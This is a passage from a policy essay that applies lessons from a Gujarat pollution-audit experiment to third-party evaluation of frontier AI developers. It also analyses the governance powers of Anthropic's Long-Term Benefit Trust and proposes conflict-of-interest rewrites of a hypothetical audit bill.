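4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, including 73% just below it. The repeat readings found that 59% exceeded it.

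Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the central pool paid them, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their character. The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still placed too many readings just under the limit.

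About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

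The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because only they were likely to face severe penalties if reports were honest. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also cannot separate the effects of the reform's parts, because they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher pay and still misreport if nobody checked the readings, and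 checks would achieve less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

Random assignment and central payment carry over to AI most easily, because a law can take the choice of evaluator away from a developer whatever the product is. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the developer would choose and pay its evaluator, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. Gujarat's central pool paid almost twice the market rate, so a legislature that wants honest audits should expect them to cost more than audits that developers buy.

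The limited supply of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. In the first year, 42 firms audited the plants in the experiment, so a plant that disliked one auditor would probably get a different one next time. If three capable evaluators served five frontier developers, each evaluator would expect to evaluate every developer again. Their staff might also hope for jobs at those developers, which a common fund cannot prevent.

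For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year. An AI evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems, so longer assignments would save it from starting again each time, but they would also give its staff longer to make friends at the company.

Rechecking works for pollution measurements but would work for only some AI evaluations. A second laboratory can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe and compare the results, and a second AI team could rerun a fixed test on a stored copy of the model. The second team could not easily check a judgement such as METR's on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because two honest teams might disagree and nobody would know the right answer. If the teams' pay depended on agreeing, they would learn to copy each other.

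Planted flaws could replace some of these checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman, who proposed that an overseer secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it. An AI agency could have a developer train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model, then pay a bonus to evaluators who found it. This would test evaluators' skill as well as their honesty, but they might become good at finding planted flaws and still miss accidental ones.

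The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Honest evaluators would have more effect under a law with penalties than under OpenAI's plan of June 2026, which gives the government no power to block a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Central payment keeps a developer's money away from its evaluators, and Anthropic has tried to create a similar separation for the people who choose most of its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's own account, describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock listing, says the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special share. The share carries no economic rights and no general vote.

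The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). If they object, they can advise the company or replace directors, but they cannot stop the release of a model themselves. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found the prospectus unclear about who would have the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

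Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a release, which gives it more power over releases than Anthropic's trustees have. But the foundation also has more to gain from a release than the trustees do, because it owns 26% of the business and would lose money if a halt hurt the company.

Outside investors did not gain control through the stock listing. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which normally lets them elect the three directors the trust does not choose. This protects the company from shareholders who care only about profit, though the founders are also large shareholders.

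The trust's majority is also less secure than it looks. One of its four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, relaying TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require its members to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic.

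The trust can therefore count on three seats, as many as the founders can. Employees, many of whom own shares, could decide a dispute over the seventh. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In October 2026 the trust did not have its majority, because it had left one of its four seats empty since May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote under the charter then in force.

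OpenAI's history suggests that staff votes matter. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in one such dispute, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten and protest.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Anthropic says existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four in office that October: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the security expert Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. None made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A fifth trustee, the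 former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees without shares can evidently still gain a job at the company. A two-year waiting period before they could join would reduce that temptation, though it might put off some candidates.

Shareholders may be able to change the trust itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, points to a clause in the original design that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the clause presented it as protection against trustee misconduct. Stokel-Walker writes that changes to the structure now need agreement from several parties, so this risk may now be smaller.

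The trust helps guard against financial bias in the choice of directors and gives outsiders some reason for confidence in that choice. It does not give Anthropic authority to make rules for other people, and the public has no part in choosing the trustees.

### An audit law that its authors cannot profit from

Suppose a large developer, an evaluator and a charitable foundation draft a bill requiring annual audits of eight frontier developers. The developer wants a predictable national rule, the evaluator wants work, and the foundation owns shares in AI companies. The table shows revised versions of the clauses they could profit from.

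| Original clause | Who could profit | Rewritten clause | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays $10 million | The large developer, whose small rivals pay a bigger share of their revenue | Developers pay a fixed share of AI revenue into a common fund | Officials must separate AI revenue from other revenue |
| Developers choose their evaluators | Developers, and lenient evaluators | An agency assigns evaluators by lottery for three years | Some evaluators start with no knowledge of the company |
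| Any competent evaluator may do the work | The evaluator that helped to write the bill | The bill's authors may not do paid audits for three years | The scheme loses scarce specialists |
| Nobody repeats the tests | Careless or dishonest evaluators | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests, and the agency plants hidden flaws | Higher fees, and more people with access to secret models |
| The Commerce Department runs the scheme | Developers whose products it promotes | A separate safety agency runs it | A slower start, and competition for staff |
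| Federal law replaces state laws at once | Developers that operate in many states | State laws stay until Congress votes that the federal audits are at least as strict | Developers keep several sets of rules, and some legislators may oppose the bill |
| The authors may sit on the agency's board | All three authors | The authors may testify in public but take no post for three years | The agency loses experienced members |
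| The foundation keeps its shares | The foundation, if audits make AI companies more valuable | It publishes its holdings and sells them before helping to draft | Possibly lower returns, and less money for grants |
| The board decides how much risk is acceptable | Whoever influences the board | A lay panel holds hearings and Congress sets the limit | Several months of delay |

The fund would need about $100 million a year if eight audits cost $80 million, repeated tests $16 million and administration $4 million. If the eight developers had $200 billion in combined AI revenue, a 0.05% levy would raise that amount. Instead of the original $10 million fee, a company with $100 billion in revenue would pay $50 million, and one with $50 million in revenue would pay $25,000. If the large developer that helped write the bill still supported it after this change, its support would be much better evidence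 of sincerity.

Barring the evaluator that helped write the bill would be harder to manage, because it could leave too few teams to do the audits. Suppose eight teams in the country can each do one such audit a year, and two of them work for that evaluator. The other six could audit only six of the eight developers that year, so two developers would have to wait. The barred evaluator could publish its methods and train other teams, but that would take time.

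Once the agency sets the fee and assigns the work by lottery, the evaluator has much less to gain from having written the bill. A 5% margin on two $10 million audits a year would earn it $1 million. A legislature that could not do without a quarter of its audit teams could let the evaluator do the work and require it to return that profit to the fund. The evaluator would still gain experience and influence, so the agency should assign other teams to repeat its tests.
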